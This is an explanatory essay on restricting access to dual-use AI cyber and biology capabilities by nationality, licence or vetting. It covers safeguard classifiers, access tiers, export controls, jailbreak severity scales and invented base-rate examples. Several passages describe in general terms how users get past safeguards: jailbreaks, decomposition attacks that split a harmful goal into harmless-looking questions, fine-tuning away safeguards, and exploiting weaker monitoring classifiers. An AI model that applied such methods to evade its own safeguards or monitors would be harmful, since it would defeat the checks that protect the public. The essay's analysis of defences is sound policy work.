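# Restricting access to dual-use AI capabilities by nationality or licence, and enforcing the restriction

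## Background: what is restricted, for whom, and by whom

Some AI models can find security flaws in software, and write code that exploits them, better than nearly all human specialists. Some can also help with laboratory biology that is useful for making both vaccines and weapons. Capabilities like these are called dual-use because they can serve protective or scientific work but can also cause serious harm. Developers and governments now limit who may use them, and they disagree about whether access should depend on a user's nationality or on a licence that the user earns by passing a check.

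The maintainer of an open-source program and a thief who wants to rob the companies that run it can give an AI model the same public code and ask, in the same words, for any flaw that would let an outsider in. The right answer is the same for both, and the model cannot observe whether it is later used to write a patch or an attack. Answering both requests helps the thief, but refusing both leaves the flaw for somebody else to find. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses almost this example, the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", and concedes that restrictions meant to prevent harm have long got in the way of good-faith work.

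The remaining option is to consider who sends the request. OpenAI's reason is that cyber risk "isn't defined by the model alone" and also depends on the user. Capability gating means giving a dual-use capability only to users who pass some test, while everyone else gets a refusal or a weaker model.

### Which models a provider can gate

For practical purposes, a model is its weights, the very large set of numbers fixed by training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. With a hosted model, the weights stay on the servers of the developer or a cloud company, and users send requests and receive answers over the internet. Every request passes through systems the provider controls, so the provider can check the account, read the request, refuse it, record it or close the account later.

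An open-weight model has no such point, because anyone can download and run it without the developer's consent. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, stress that developers cannot recall these models after release, and that users can get round the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on data they choose. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise dates the loss of control to the moment of publication. The developer can therefore decide whether to restrict access only once, before publication. It can attach terms that forbid attacks, but nothing in the download enforces them. A cloud company that hosts an open-weight model can screen its own customers, but a customer it turns away can run the same model on rented machines.

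Anthropic, one of the leading US developers, gates a hosted model by offering it under two names. Claude Fable is the public version, and Claude Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, is for organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Much of the difference lies in safeguard classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how Anthropic set them for Fable 5. They blocked clear attacks (such as a request to build a chain of exploits), ambiguous requests (such as a search for vulnerabilities), and a wide margin of requests that were probably harmless. An older model answered the blocked requests instead. The maintainer's request in the example above would have counted as ambiguous. Starting with Fable 5.1, Anthropic has since let the public version look for vulnerabilities but not develop exploits for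 them.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Most jailbreaks unlock one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak would unlock a whole class of harmful ones. Anthropic reported at the end of June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and that full resistance is probably impossible for any model. To the extent that a jailbreak works, it gives members of the public capabilities the provider meant to keep for vetted users, and checks on who qualifies for access will not catch it.

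Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak that the company believes led to the US order of June 2026 as, in essence, asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws, which is the same request a maintainer would make. Anthropic is an interested party, and it later added that in one instance the model had also written code to demonstrate an exploit.

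### The events of 2026

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, traces staged access to 2019, when OpenAI released its model GPT-2 in steps while it studied the risk of disinformation. The recent sequence of events began on 5 February 2026, when OpenAI announced a pilot of vetted access for security work. On 7 April Anthropic announced *Project Glasswing* (2026), which gave access to Claude Mythos Preview only to a named group of large companies, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. On 2 June Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would add about 150 organisations, and on the same day President Trump signed an executive order on voluntary government review of advanced models. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered it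 to keep both from every foreign national, and the company, which could not reliably check nationality in real time, switched them off for everyone. The government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. On 21 July Google DeepMind (2026) announced a cybersecurity model for governments and trusted partners only, and on 6 October Anthropic replaced its single level of vetted access with three.

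The programmes remain open in December 2026. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has tiers called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access, and individuals can apply only for Defense. OpenAI's Daybreak has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for authorised attacks on one's own systems or a consenting client's, and individuals can apply only for Blue. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* accepts organisations after a background check. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* directs life scientists to a separate verification programme, and OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* serves selected institutions that already have a contract with the company.

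All three companies rely on vetting, and none lists citizenship among the conditions on its cybersecurity programme page. However, *License to model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer, reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the June episode to allow it to collect data on citizenship and nationality.

### Six tests for admission

RUSI divides those seeking access into governments that want to inspect a model, independent evaluators who test its safety, and defenders who want to repair their own systems. The tests below mostly concern defenders, by far the largest group and the hardest to tell from attackers.

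The easiest test to apply is location, meaning where a connection seems to come from or where a customer is established. Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* reports that Anthropic can ban accounts that try to connect from places it does not serve.

Nationality is a legal tie between a person and a state, wherever the person is. The order of 12 June used this test and covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. US export law uses a somewhat narrower category, "foreign person", which excludes lawful permanent residents and protected refugees and asylees. An organisation counts as a foreign person if it was not set up under US law.

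Restrictions on companies can also depend on ownership, which may point to a different country from the office or the staff. One example is a US rule on advanced chips that took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, presented the rule as a way to stop customers from getting round chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. The rule also adds licence requirements based on location, for chips going to five countries, including Singapore and Brazil. Ownership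 can override this location test, because qualifying buyers with a US parent are exempt, subject to reporting.

Identity verification establishes that a person or company exists and is who they claim to be. Unlike the other tests, it does not by itself sort anyone into friend or foe. Anthropic asks an individual for a government photo ID and perhaps a live selfie. It also asks an organisation for its legal name, address and registration number. Banks call this a know-your-customer (KYC) check, and stricter versions also cover who owns the customer and what the customer intends. A thief with a clean record and a real passport passes the basic check, but the provider then has a name to ban or give to the police.

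A professional credential measures skill and occupation. For its Red Team tier, Anthropic accepts, among other evidence, certificates in offensive security, published research or a redacted report of an earlier test. The weakness of such a certificate is that a good attacker has the same skills. The credential still adds some assurance, because its holder has a career they could lose.

Finally, access can be limited to a named list of chosen organisations. Project Glasswing began this way. Who gets on the list depends on the judgement of whoever drew it up, and the listed organisations must then decide which of their employees can use the model.

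Suppose that an Indian citizen works in London for a US bank, on the team that tests the bank's own defences. A location test admits her if the rule is "countries that the provider serves" and excludes her if the rule is "inside the United States". A nationality rule like the June order excludes her, and a transfer to New York would not have helped. An exemption for British citizens would not help her either, although she lives and works in Britain. Her American colleague passes the nationality test, and so would an American criminal. She passes an ownership test because the bank's parent is American, while a British citizen who does the same job for a Chinese bank fails. Her passport should get her through an identity check. She does well on a credential test if she has a certificate and a few published findings, but a colleague in the mortgage department does not. If access depends on a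 list of approved organisations, her employer matters. JPMorganChase was among the launch partners of Project Glasswing, so if she works there, her employer had the model in April. If she works for a rival, her employer may well have had no access.

Her intentions were the same for every test. Each test uses a checkable fact as a proxy for intent, which nobody can observe directly. Current programmes combine several tests, typically identity, credentials and limits on the number of users. The June order used only nationality, so passing the other tests could not have made up for hers.

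### Three things called a licence

People on all sides of this debate speak of "licensing", and they mean at least three different things.

An export licence is a government's permission to provide a controlled item to a given recipient. The supplier holds the licence and usually applies for it. According to Khawam, the letter of 12 June meant that Anthropic now needed a licence to export the two models to any foreign person. In the United States, BIS handles such licences and can require one from a single company for a single product by sending an "is informed" letter. HSF Kramer considers the June order the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models, the most capable of their time. The order also applied to foreign persons in the United States, because US law treats releasing controlled technology to them there as an export to their country, known as a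 "deemed export". Lawyers have not settled whether answering a request on a hosted model is an export at all.

A user licence is a credential, held by the user, which shows that an authority or a provider has vetted them for a restricted capability. At present the closest equivalent is a provider's own approval, which requires no statute because the provider owns the service and sets its terms. Anthropic's approval does not apply at OpenAI, or even to the applicant's other Anthropic accounts, and Anthropic may withdraw it at its sole discretion. A legislature could create a public credential, more like a driving licence, that every provider had to honour.

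The US government has instead begun to take part in the companies' own decisions about who gets access. Anthropic reviews every application for its Specialized tier together with the government. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report from July, cited two unnamed people who said officials were deciding which organisations got the newest models. A White House official replied that the White House does not provide approvals for AI releases, which does not address whether officials choose the users.

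Where a release licence is required, a developer cannot release a model to anyone without it. Only a legislature can create such a requirement without existing statutory authority. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that US courts would quickly stop an executive permit system that lacked this authority. The executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), avoids this problem on its face because the framework it sets up is voluntary. Developers can give the government a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can choose those partners together with the government. Under Section 3(c), none of this may be read as authority for mandatory licensing. In China, by contrast, a registration process has become a licensing regime with a state veto over which AI products citizens can use, according to the James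 Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida.

Critics think the United States has ended up with a release licence anyway. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites the restricted release of GPT-5.6 two weeks after the order against Anthropic. OpenAI had planned an open launch, but at the government's request it gave the model to a small group of partners and delayed the general launch until it received approval, which Axios reported on 8 July. The Center is a progressive think tank openly hostile to this administration, but OpenAI itself announced the request, so the core of the story does not depend on the Center's account. It is plausible but unproven that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. According to the Center, the administration finished its voluntary framework in early August and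 declined to publish it. *The Many Open Questions*, by the same author (Conner, 2026), reports that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covers.

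## Deciding which uses to restrict

A rule about who may use a capability must first describe the capability precisely enough for software to apply the description to each incoming request. Such descriptions have proved hard to write in cybersecurity and pathogen biology, because protective and harmful work consist largely of the same steps.

### What the text of a request leaves out

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, asks whether a model should explain which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Vaccine designers need this information because vaccines train the body to recognise such features. Someone who wanted a virus to escape the immune system would need it too, and would ask for it in the same words. Wybitul calls this the dual-use dilemma and places such requests in a grey zone between the clearly harmless and the clearly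 harmful.

A model trained to weigh context may answer a user who says she works on vaccines and refuse one who mentions a grudge. Wybitul objects that the user supplies all of this evidence and an attacker can easily invent it. He finds the same weakness in filters that read the conversation from outside the model. Unlearning is meant to delete dangerous knowledge from a model after training, but it often only hides the knowledge. Where it does succeed, vaccine designers lose access to that knowledge too.

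Attackers can also split a harmful project into a series of small questions, which researchers call a decomposition attack. A model will usually refuse a request that states a forbidden goal, but each small question could come from a student, and the attacker puts the answers together afterwards. Making the model harder to jailbreak does not prevent this, because the attacker never has to get past a safeguard. A filter strict enough to block the small questions would also block students who ask them.

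The overlap extends beyond individual questions to whole lines of work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) notes that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research that isolated toxic components of snake venom. Similarly, a security tester hired to break into a company's network will look for a way in, raise her own privileges and move from machine to machine, as an intruder would. Anthropic concedes that the two cases differ only in who is doing the work and under what authorisation.

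### Wybitul's remedy

Wybitul proposes that providers refuse grey-zone requests by default instead of guessing whether to allow them. Users could unlock these requests by proving something about themselves that is hard to fake. Setting this up takes four steps.

The provider and outside experts first sort sensitive knowledge into content categories by subject and risk. Existing safety rules mostly name whole organisms or compounds, which is too coarse. The experts would therefore break work with a dangerous pathogen into pieces of knowledge and rate each by how often it is used for harmless and for harmful purposes. Wybitul cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose schedules list precursors as well as weapons, as evidence that this is possible, at least sometimes.

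Each category then gets a verification requirement. In one illustration for pathogen biology, basic knowledge stays open to everyone, protocols for CRISPR gene editing require an identity check, and information about viral surface proteins requires a biosafety certificate. The identity check costs less than $2 per user. It would mainly deter misuse and leave a trail for investigators, while the certificate would be evidence that its holder can handle dangerous material responsibly.

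The third step is to classify what the model writes, as it writes it. Wybitul considers three designs:

- The provider could train separate models for separate groups of users. This is the most robust design, because the public model would lack the restricted knowledge altogether, but the provider might have to maintain dozens of models.
- A single model could keep each sensitive subject in its own module, and an external mechanism would check the user's credentials whenever a module became active. An attacker who kept the module inactive would also lose the knowledge in it. This design was entirely theoretical when Wybitul proposed it.
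- A separate classifier could read the output, as many providers' classifiers already do. For reasons of speed, such classifiers are sometimes less capable than the model they watch, and attackers can exploit the gap.

The system's response depends on the risk and on the classifier's confidence that a request is for a restricted use. When confidence is high, the system refuses and shows the user which verification would unlock the answer. When confidence is lower, it might let the model answer but log the exchange in more detail and review the text before the user sees it. Repeated violations could lead to tighter restrictions.

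To show that the burden on users is bearable, Wybitul imagines a badly calibrated version that requires verification for every question about pathogens. He estimates that this would add friction to 0.85% of queries. His figure is based on the Anthropic Economic Index, a dataset of a million anonymised conversations on the free and Pro versions of Claude. He counted the conversations whose topic labels contained words such as "virus", "immune" or "infect". Conversations about biology of any kind made up 2.98%. For comparison, he notes that one existing classifier system wrongly refused about 0.5% of queries.

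The estimate is rough because his keywords also include "cell" and "neuro", which match a lot of biology unrelated to pathogens, and because the sample leaves out the companies and laboratories that connect to the model through its programming interface. An average over all users also hides how much they differ. Most people never ask about viruses, whereas a virologist might meet the check in nearly every session until she had her certificate. The 0.85% is good evidence that the system would be practical for a provider, but little evidence that the scientists most affected would put up with it.

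Wybitul's argument is strongest for requests that providers already refuse. If a provider offers verification instead of refusing outright, legitimate users lose nothing and may gain an answer. Requiring verification for questions that models now answer freely is harder to justify, and he accepts that even a perfect system would burden legitimate users. He thinks the burden is worthwhile in pathogen biology, partly because frontier models outscored 94% of expert virologists on a virology test by Götting and colleagues.

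He also acknowledges several objections. Every piece of some harmful knowledge may also be essential to harmless work, in which case no choice of categories will separate the two. Some certificates are hard to get, and some countries do not offer them, which would shut out legitimate researchers there unless providers approved them by hand. Classifiers make mistakes. The system would also link real names to sensitive questions, which creates a risk of surveillance and leaks. Wybitul did not test the scheme, so how often these problems would arise is unknown.

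### How Anthropic set the classifiers on Fable 5

Anthropic's arrangement for Fable and Mythos broadly resembles Wybitul's scheme, but its categories are much coarser. In early July 2026, Anthropic published the four categories that its cybersecurity classifiers are meant to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
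| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing malware | Allow; most blocks are errors |

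Anthropic prohibits this category of uses because it considers the benefit to attackers far greater than the benefit to defenders. It acknowledges that defenders use some of the listed techniques, such as evading detection software.

The line between the two dual-use categories depends on other companies' products. Searching for a flaw is high-risk if widely available models would miss the flaw and low-risk otherwise, so the line moves whenever a competitor releases a better model. A maintainer who asks for a check of her code cannot know in advance which kind of flaw it contains, and a classifier cannot determine this from her request. The classifier has to rely on the answer as it is generated, or on signs of how difficult the task is.

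Anthropic handles this uncertainty with a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers also block. If a classifier slightly underestimates how harmful a request is, the request is still blocked. The margin also protects against weak jailbreaks, since one that gets a user only slightly past the boundary will usually unlock something harmless. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch. Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but this average, too, includes many people who never ask about security or biology.

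Blocked cybersecurity requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This rerouting makes false alarms less disruptive because the user gets a weaker answer instead of none. It also means the classifiers withhold only the abilities that the newer model has and Opus 4.8 lacks. Opus 4.8's own safeguards determine how much it helps an attacker.

At the end of June, after Amazon researchers had reported a way round the safeguards, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases. The company said the classifier would also flag more routine coding and debugging requests, which its own table of categories lists as benign. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports that some security professionals had already complained about blocks on routine defensive work, and predicts that the change would make Fable 5 even harder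 to use for defence.

Anthropic later loosened its restrictions with Fable 5.1, letting the public version search for vulnerabilities. It said users of its coding tool could expect around 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of that drop comes from the policy change, so the figure overstates how much better the classifiers had become at telling good requests from bad. Requests for penetration testing and for scanning compiled programs for flaws still went to a weaker model.

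The biology classifiers were even broader at first, blocking almost all biology queries when Fable 5 launched. Anthropic says that waiting for more precise filters would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. On 7 August it announced an update that cut biology-related rerouting by about 85% in its tests. It had rewritten the rules behind the classifier, with detailed exceptions for benign uses, and retrained it. The update mostly helped people asking about symptoms, laboratory results or coursework. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

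Independent measurements also suggest that better classifiers can reduce mistaken refusals but cannot resolve dual-use requests. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, tested 52 models on 542 prompts that 15 specialists had written by hand. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* classifies 249 of the prompts as ones a model should refuse to everyone and 144 as ones it should answer for everyone. When cautious models wrongly refused a harmless prompt, it was usually close to a dangerous topic, which suggests that a clearer definition of the boundary would help. Google seems to have achieved this with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused almost 30% more of the dangerous and dual-use prompts after a change to its safeguards and still answered the harmless ones as readily as before. For the other 149 prompts, which concern dual-use research, SecureBio recommends refusing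 the general public and answering verified researchers, which a classifier cannot do if it sees only the prompt.

### Why rare harm makes false alarms common

When harmful requests are rare, even an accurate classifier blocks mostly benign ones. In an invented example, a provider receives 10 million requests, of which 1 in 10,000, or 1,000 in total, are harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It therefore blocks 990 harmful requests and 99,990 benign ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 blocked requests are harmful.

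Suppose next that users can present a credential to override the block, and that this unblocks 95% of the benign requests the classifier had stopped and 5% of the harmful ones.

| Invented example | Classifier alone | Classifier and credential |
|---|---|---|
| Benign requests blocked | 99,990 | about 5,000 |
| Harmful requests stopped | 990 | about 940 |
| Harmful requests answered | 10 | about 60 |
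| Harmful share of all blocked requests | about 1% | about 16% |

The credential removes 95% of the false alarms, but it also lets six times as many harmful requests succeed. Roughly 1,900 benign requests go through for each additional harmful answer. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage a harmful answer can do. It looks worthwhile if the typical result is one more crude piece of malware, but reckless if one of those 50 answers could help somebody start an epidemic. This is a reason to demand stronger credentials for dangerous biology than for most security work.

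With the credential in place, the provider would gain more from better vetting than from a better classifier. Of the 60 harmful requests that now succeed, the classifier missed 10, and the other 50 were allowed because the user held a credential. Even a perfect classifier would not stop those 50.

Real programmes will not match these assumptions. The 5% assumes that attackers obtain credentials at a fixed low rate, but attackers have a strong reason to seek them out, and one stolen credential can be used for thousands of requests. The 95% assumes that almost every legitimate user applies and qualifies, but students and hobbyists may not. The result also depends heavily on how rare harmful requests are. If only 1 request in a million were harmful, the classifier alone would block about 10,000 benign requests for each harmful one it stopped.

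A 99% catch rate is probably also generous. Anthropic's figure of over 99% for its June classifier covers only one known technique. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude assess the safety of each conversation just after responding. On Fable 5, with a false-positive rate of 1%, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The stronger classifier also makes mistakes, so these percentages measure agreement between the two systems, not the share of real misuse caught. The method helps choose conversations for human review, where a false alarm takes some of a reviewer's time but need not interrupt the user.

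### Grading jailbreaks

No margin is wide enough to stop every jailbreak, so developers and governments also have to decide which ones matter. In June 2026 they had no agreed way of doing so. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, wrote two weeks after the order against Anthropic that the exact severity of the problem behind it was still in dispute. When the order was lifted, Anthropic proposed to score each jailbreak on four criteria:

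1. Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that are already available, including weaker AI models.
2. Breadth: how many different offensive tasks the same technique works for.
3. Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
4. Discoverability: how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill in handling language models, so a jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other. The draft Anthropic published in early July combines the four scores into a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is level 0, whatever its other scores. Assessors may raise the calculated level, for instance if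 no fix is in sight, but not lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find it before then would have scored high because, under the draft's assumptions, no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

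This moving baseline is sensible, because blocking what anyone can get elsewhere protects nobody. It also suits Anthropic, which drafted it. Anthropic argued in its defence in June that weaker models could reproduce everything in the Amazon report, which would put the jailbreak at or near level 0 on its own scale. The baseline also depends on which tools count as widely available, and a developer and a government may well disagree about that.

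A scale is of little use unless people report jailbreaks. After the June order, Anthropic opened a reporting programme that AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes as unusually transparent. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. But the programme pays nothing and covers only cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5.

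The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since proposed a common scale for jailbreaks in the style of CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of software flaws (Ferreira, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, 10 November 2026). It grades them by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's four criteria. The Forum's director told a congressional subcommittee in June that its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). Anthropic had started its draft with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the Forum's proposal probably continues that work. The proposal does not bind any government, and the disagreement in June was between a company and a government.

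### Two earlier attempts to draw the line

Governments had already tried to define dangerous hacking tools in December 2013 through the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among about forty states to coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. Its members added controls aimed at companies that sold surveillance and hacking tools to repressive governments. They defined "intrusion software", roughly, as software that is designed to evade monitoring tools or defeat a device's protections, and that also extracts or alters data or makes a program run instructions from outside. The controls covered the systems that generate, operate or deliver intrusion software and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

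This definition described what software does, and software written for defensive research often does the same things. To prove that a flaw is real, a researcher commonly writes a small program that gets past a protection and makes the target run outside instructions. If she explained her method to the maker of the flawed software in another country, she was arguably exporting technology for developing intrusion software. In May 2015, BIS proposed rules that would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. Many security companies and researchers objected, and Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences.

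BIS shelved the proposal, and the United States renegotiated the text with the other members. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. The US rules took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original wording, with a broad exception for cybersecurity exports.

The members kept their technical definition but added exemptions that depend on purpose and recipient, so an explanation of a flaw needs no licence if it goes to the people responsible for fixing it. Wybitul's proposal similarly shifts the test from the content of a message to its context. The eight years are also a warning that a mistake in an international control list can outlast the technology it describes. Anthropic, by contrast, reversed its own rule on searching for vulnerabilities within months, because a provider can retrain a classifier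 without anybody else's agreement.

The second attempt, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), proposes four risk levels for AI tools trained on biological data, for example to design proteins or predict how a virus will behave. Carter and Butchello wrote this voluntary guidance for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats, after interviewing developers and biosecurity experts. A tool's level depends first on whether somebody could use it for one of a list of harmful purposes. The level can then rise if the model was trained on new experimental data, can produce working designs unlike anything in nature, or can generalise across many organisms.

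| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may download the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | Broad model of protein or gene sequences that nobody has validated by experiment | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one virus used in gene therapy | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
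| 4, high | Learns from genomes of high-risk pathogens, with new experiments to validate it | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason |

The Wassenaar definition sorted tools into controlled and uncontrolled, while Carter and Butchello specify a check for each level, with stricter checks for more dangerous tools. At levels 2 to 4, they set a check one step milder for a hosted version than for a download, because the host keeps control of the tool. Google DeepMind already does something similar with AlphaFold 3, its protein structure model. Anyone can use a hosted version, but only users with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights.

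The sequence model covers much of life but is at a lower level than a tool that works on a single virus, so breadth alone does not decide the level. Carter and Butchello give weight to whether a tool has a specific ability that would help with misuse, and to whether experiments have confirmed that it works.

Assigning the levels is the difficult part. A proper assessment needs people who understand how weapons programmes work and where they get stuck, and Carter and Butchello acknowledge that many developers have no access to such people. They also say there is no established best practice for assigning levels, so two developers with similar tools could choose different ones.

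Setting a single access level works for specialised tools because they have a narrow range of uses. A general model like Fable 5 can explain a blood test and advise on virology in the same conversation. A single level for the whole model would either give everyone access to both or require patients to prove a legitimate scientific purpose before asking about their own results. The provider of a general model therefore still has to sort requests one at a time.

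## Nationality as the test for access

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used nationality as its only test for access. Its letter to Anthropic was not public at the time, and *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) noted that outsiders knew the department's reasoning mostly at second hand. To judge the test fairly, readers have to assemble the case for it from older law and practice.

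### The case for a nationality test

A state can pressure its own citizens in ways it can't pressure other people. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges citizens and organisations to support state intelligence work. Officials can also apply softer pressure by delaying a passport renewal or visiting someone's parents. A Chinese engineer in California who wants nothing to do with Beijing may still find it harder than an American colleague would to refuse a request from its officials. States want the capabilities these models offer. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets.

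Critics can answer that much of this hold comes from things a passport does not record. A naturalised American whose parents live in Shanghai is open to the same pressure, while a Chinese citizen who left at the age of four and has no relatives there is much less exposed to it. The 2025 case also gives the critics some support. The group gained access to Anthropic's model although the company does not offer it in China, and an intelligence service is the applicant least likely to show its real papers.

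Offenders are also harder to punish if they live in countries that will not extradite them. China and Russia do not extradite their own citizens, and the five Chinese military officers whom US prosecutors charged with hacking in 2014 have never stood trial. If prison deters such users less, it makes sense to demand more of them before granting access. That argument concerns where users live, which the June order ignored, rather than their nationality. If the Indian security tester from the earlier example misuses a model in London, British police can arrest her and a British court can send her to the United States, but US prosecutors cannot have an American arrested for doing the same from Moscow.

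Another argument is that a government owes protection to its own people first. If only some defenders can have early access to a model that finds software flaws, the US government may reasonably choose an American hospital over a French one. Few people would reject this principle outright, but it supports early access for Americans much better than it supports a ban on foreigners. The American hospital runs software that people all over the world write and repair, so it may stay exposed if a foreign maintainer without the model misses a flaw.

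The rule is also short, and officials can issue it overnight without judging anyone's character. Hoefer makes a related argument about which models to control. A broad rule is far easier to administer than one that requires officials to work out how much a model adds to what an adversary can already do, and a government that waits for certainty may act too late, because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. The same reasoning could favour a crude rule about users. In June, however, the rule was simple only for the department that wrote it, and Anthropic had no way to apply it.

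### The case against, and what supporters can reply

A nationality test misses domestic offenders and citizens who work for another state. The 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, are the best-known misuse of a dangerous pathogen in the United States. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an American scientist at an Army laboratory, was responsible for them.

In a 2010 consultation on US arms rules, one commenter wanted to keep a test based on nationality or place of birth. The commenter cited the recent prosecutions of Chi Mak, Greg Chung and Noshir Gowadia, three engineers accused of passing military technology to China. The State Department replied in *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2011) that all three were naturalised US citizens and would have failed a test of their contacts with restricted countries.

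A citizenship test would indeed have admitted them. A birthplace test would have drawn attention to Mak and Chung, who were born in China, but Gowadia was born in India, so his birthplace would not have suggested a link to China. The department's second claim deserves some caution because investigators already knew about the men's contacts by then, and an employer with a questionnaire might not have discovered them.

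Supporters of the test can reply that no test catches everyone. Recruiting an American takes a foreign intelligence service longer, and exposes it to more risk, than sending one of its own people. That is a fair reply, but it means the test's value depends on how much time and risk it adds.

The moral objection is that most people receive their nationality at birth and cannot change it by behaving well. This objection also has a history in American research. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) describe a series of high-profile indictments of Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed on further investigation. In a 2021 survey they cite, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt the US government had racially profiled them.

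Supporters can reply that states routinely distinguish by nationality, at borders and in elections, and that no foreigner has a right to use an American company's model. This argument has some force in the case of a customer abroad, but much less in the case of a foreign engineer whom the United States admitted and an American company hired, and who would lose the tools she uses in her job.

RUSI objects to the restriction on behalf of allies, whose users lost access overnight in June. Foreign defenders also lose access. Supporters can partly answer this objection by exempting some countries, but that changes the rule substantially.

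### An invented example

Suppose that 1,000,000 people apply for a restricted capability and 600,000 of them are foreign. If all were admitted, 100 would misuse their access, 80 of them foreign. Nationality then helps somewhat to predict misuse, since 1 in 7,500 foreign applicants would misuse their access, compared with 1 in 20,000 domestic applicants.

A bar on applicants from a few listed countries, instead of on all foreign applicants, would apply to 50,000 of the applicants and 40 of the misusers.

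| Invented example | Innocent applicants excluded | Misusers stopped | Misusers left | Innocent people excluded per misuser stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar on all foreign applicants | 599,920 | 80 | 20 | about 7,500 |
| Bar on listed countries | 49,960 | 40 | 60 | about 1,250 |
| Extending the bar from the list to all foreigners | 549,960 more | 40 more | 40 fewer | about 13,750 |

Turning applicants away at random would exclude 9,999 innocent people for each misuser. By that measure, barring all foreign applicants is only about a quarter better than chance, while barring only those from listed countries is eight times better. The additional exclusions from extending the bar to all other foreign applicants are, taken alone, worse than chance, because the listed countries already account for half of the foreign misusers and the remaining foreign applicants are less likely to be misusers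 than the average applicant.

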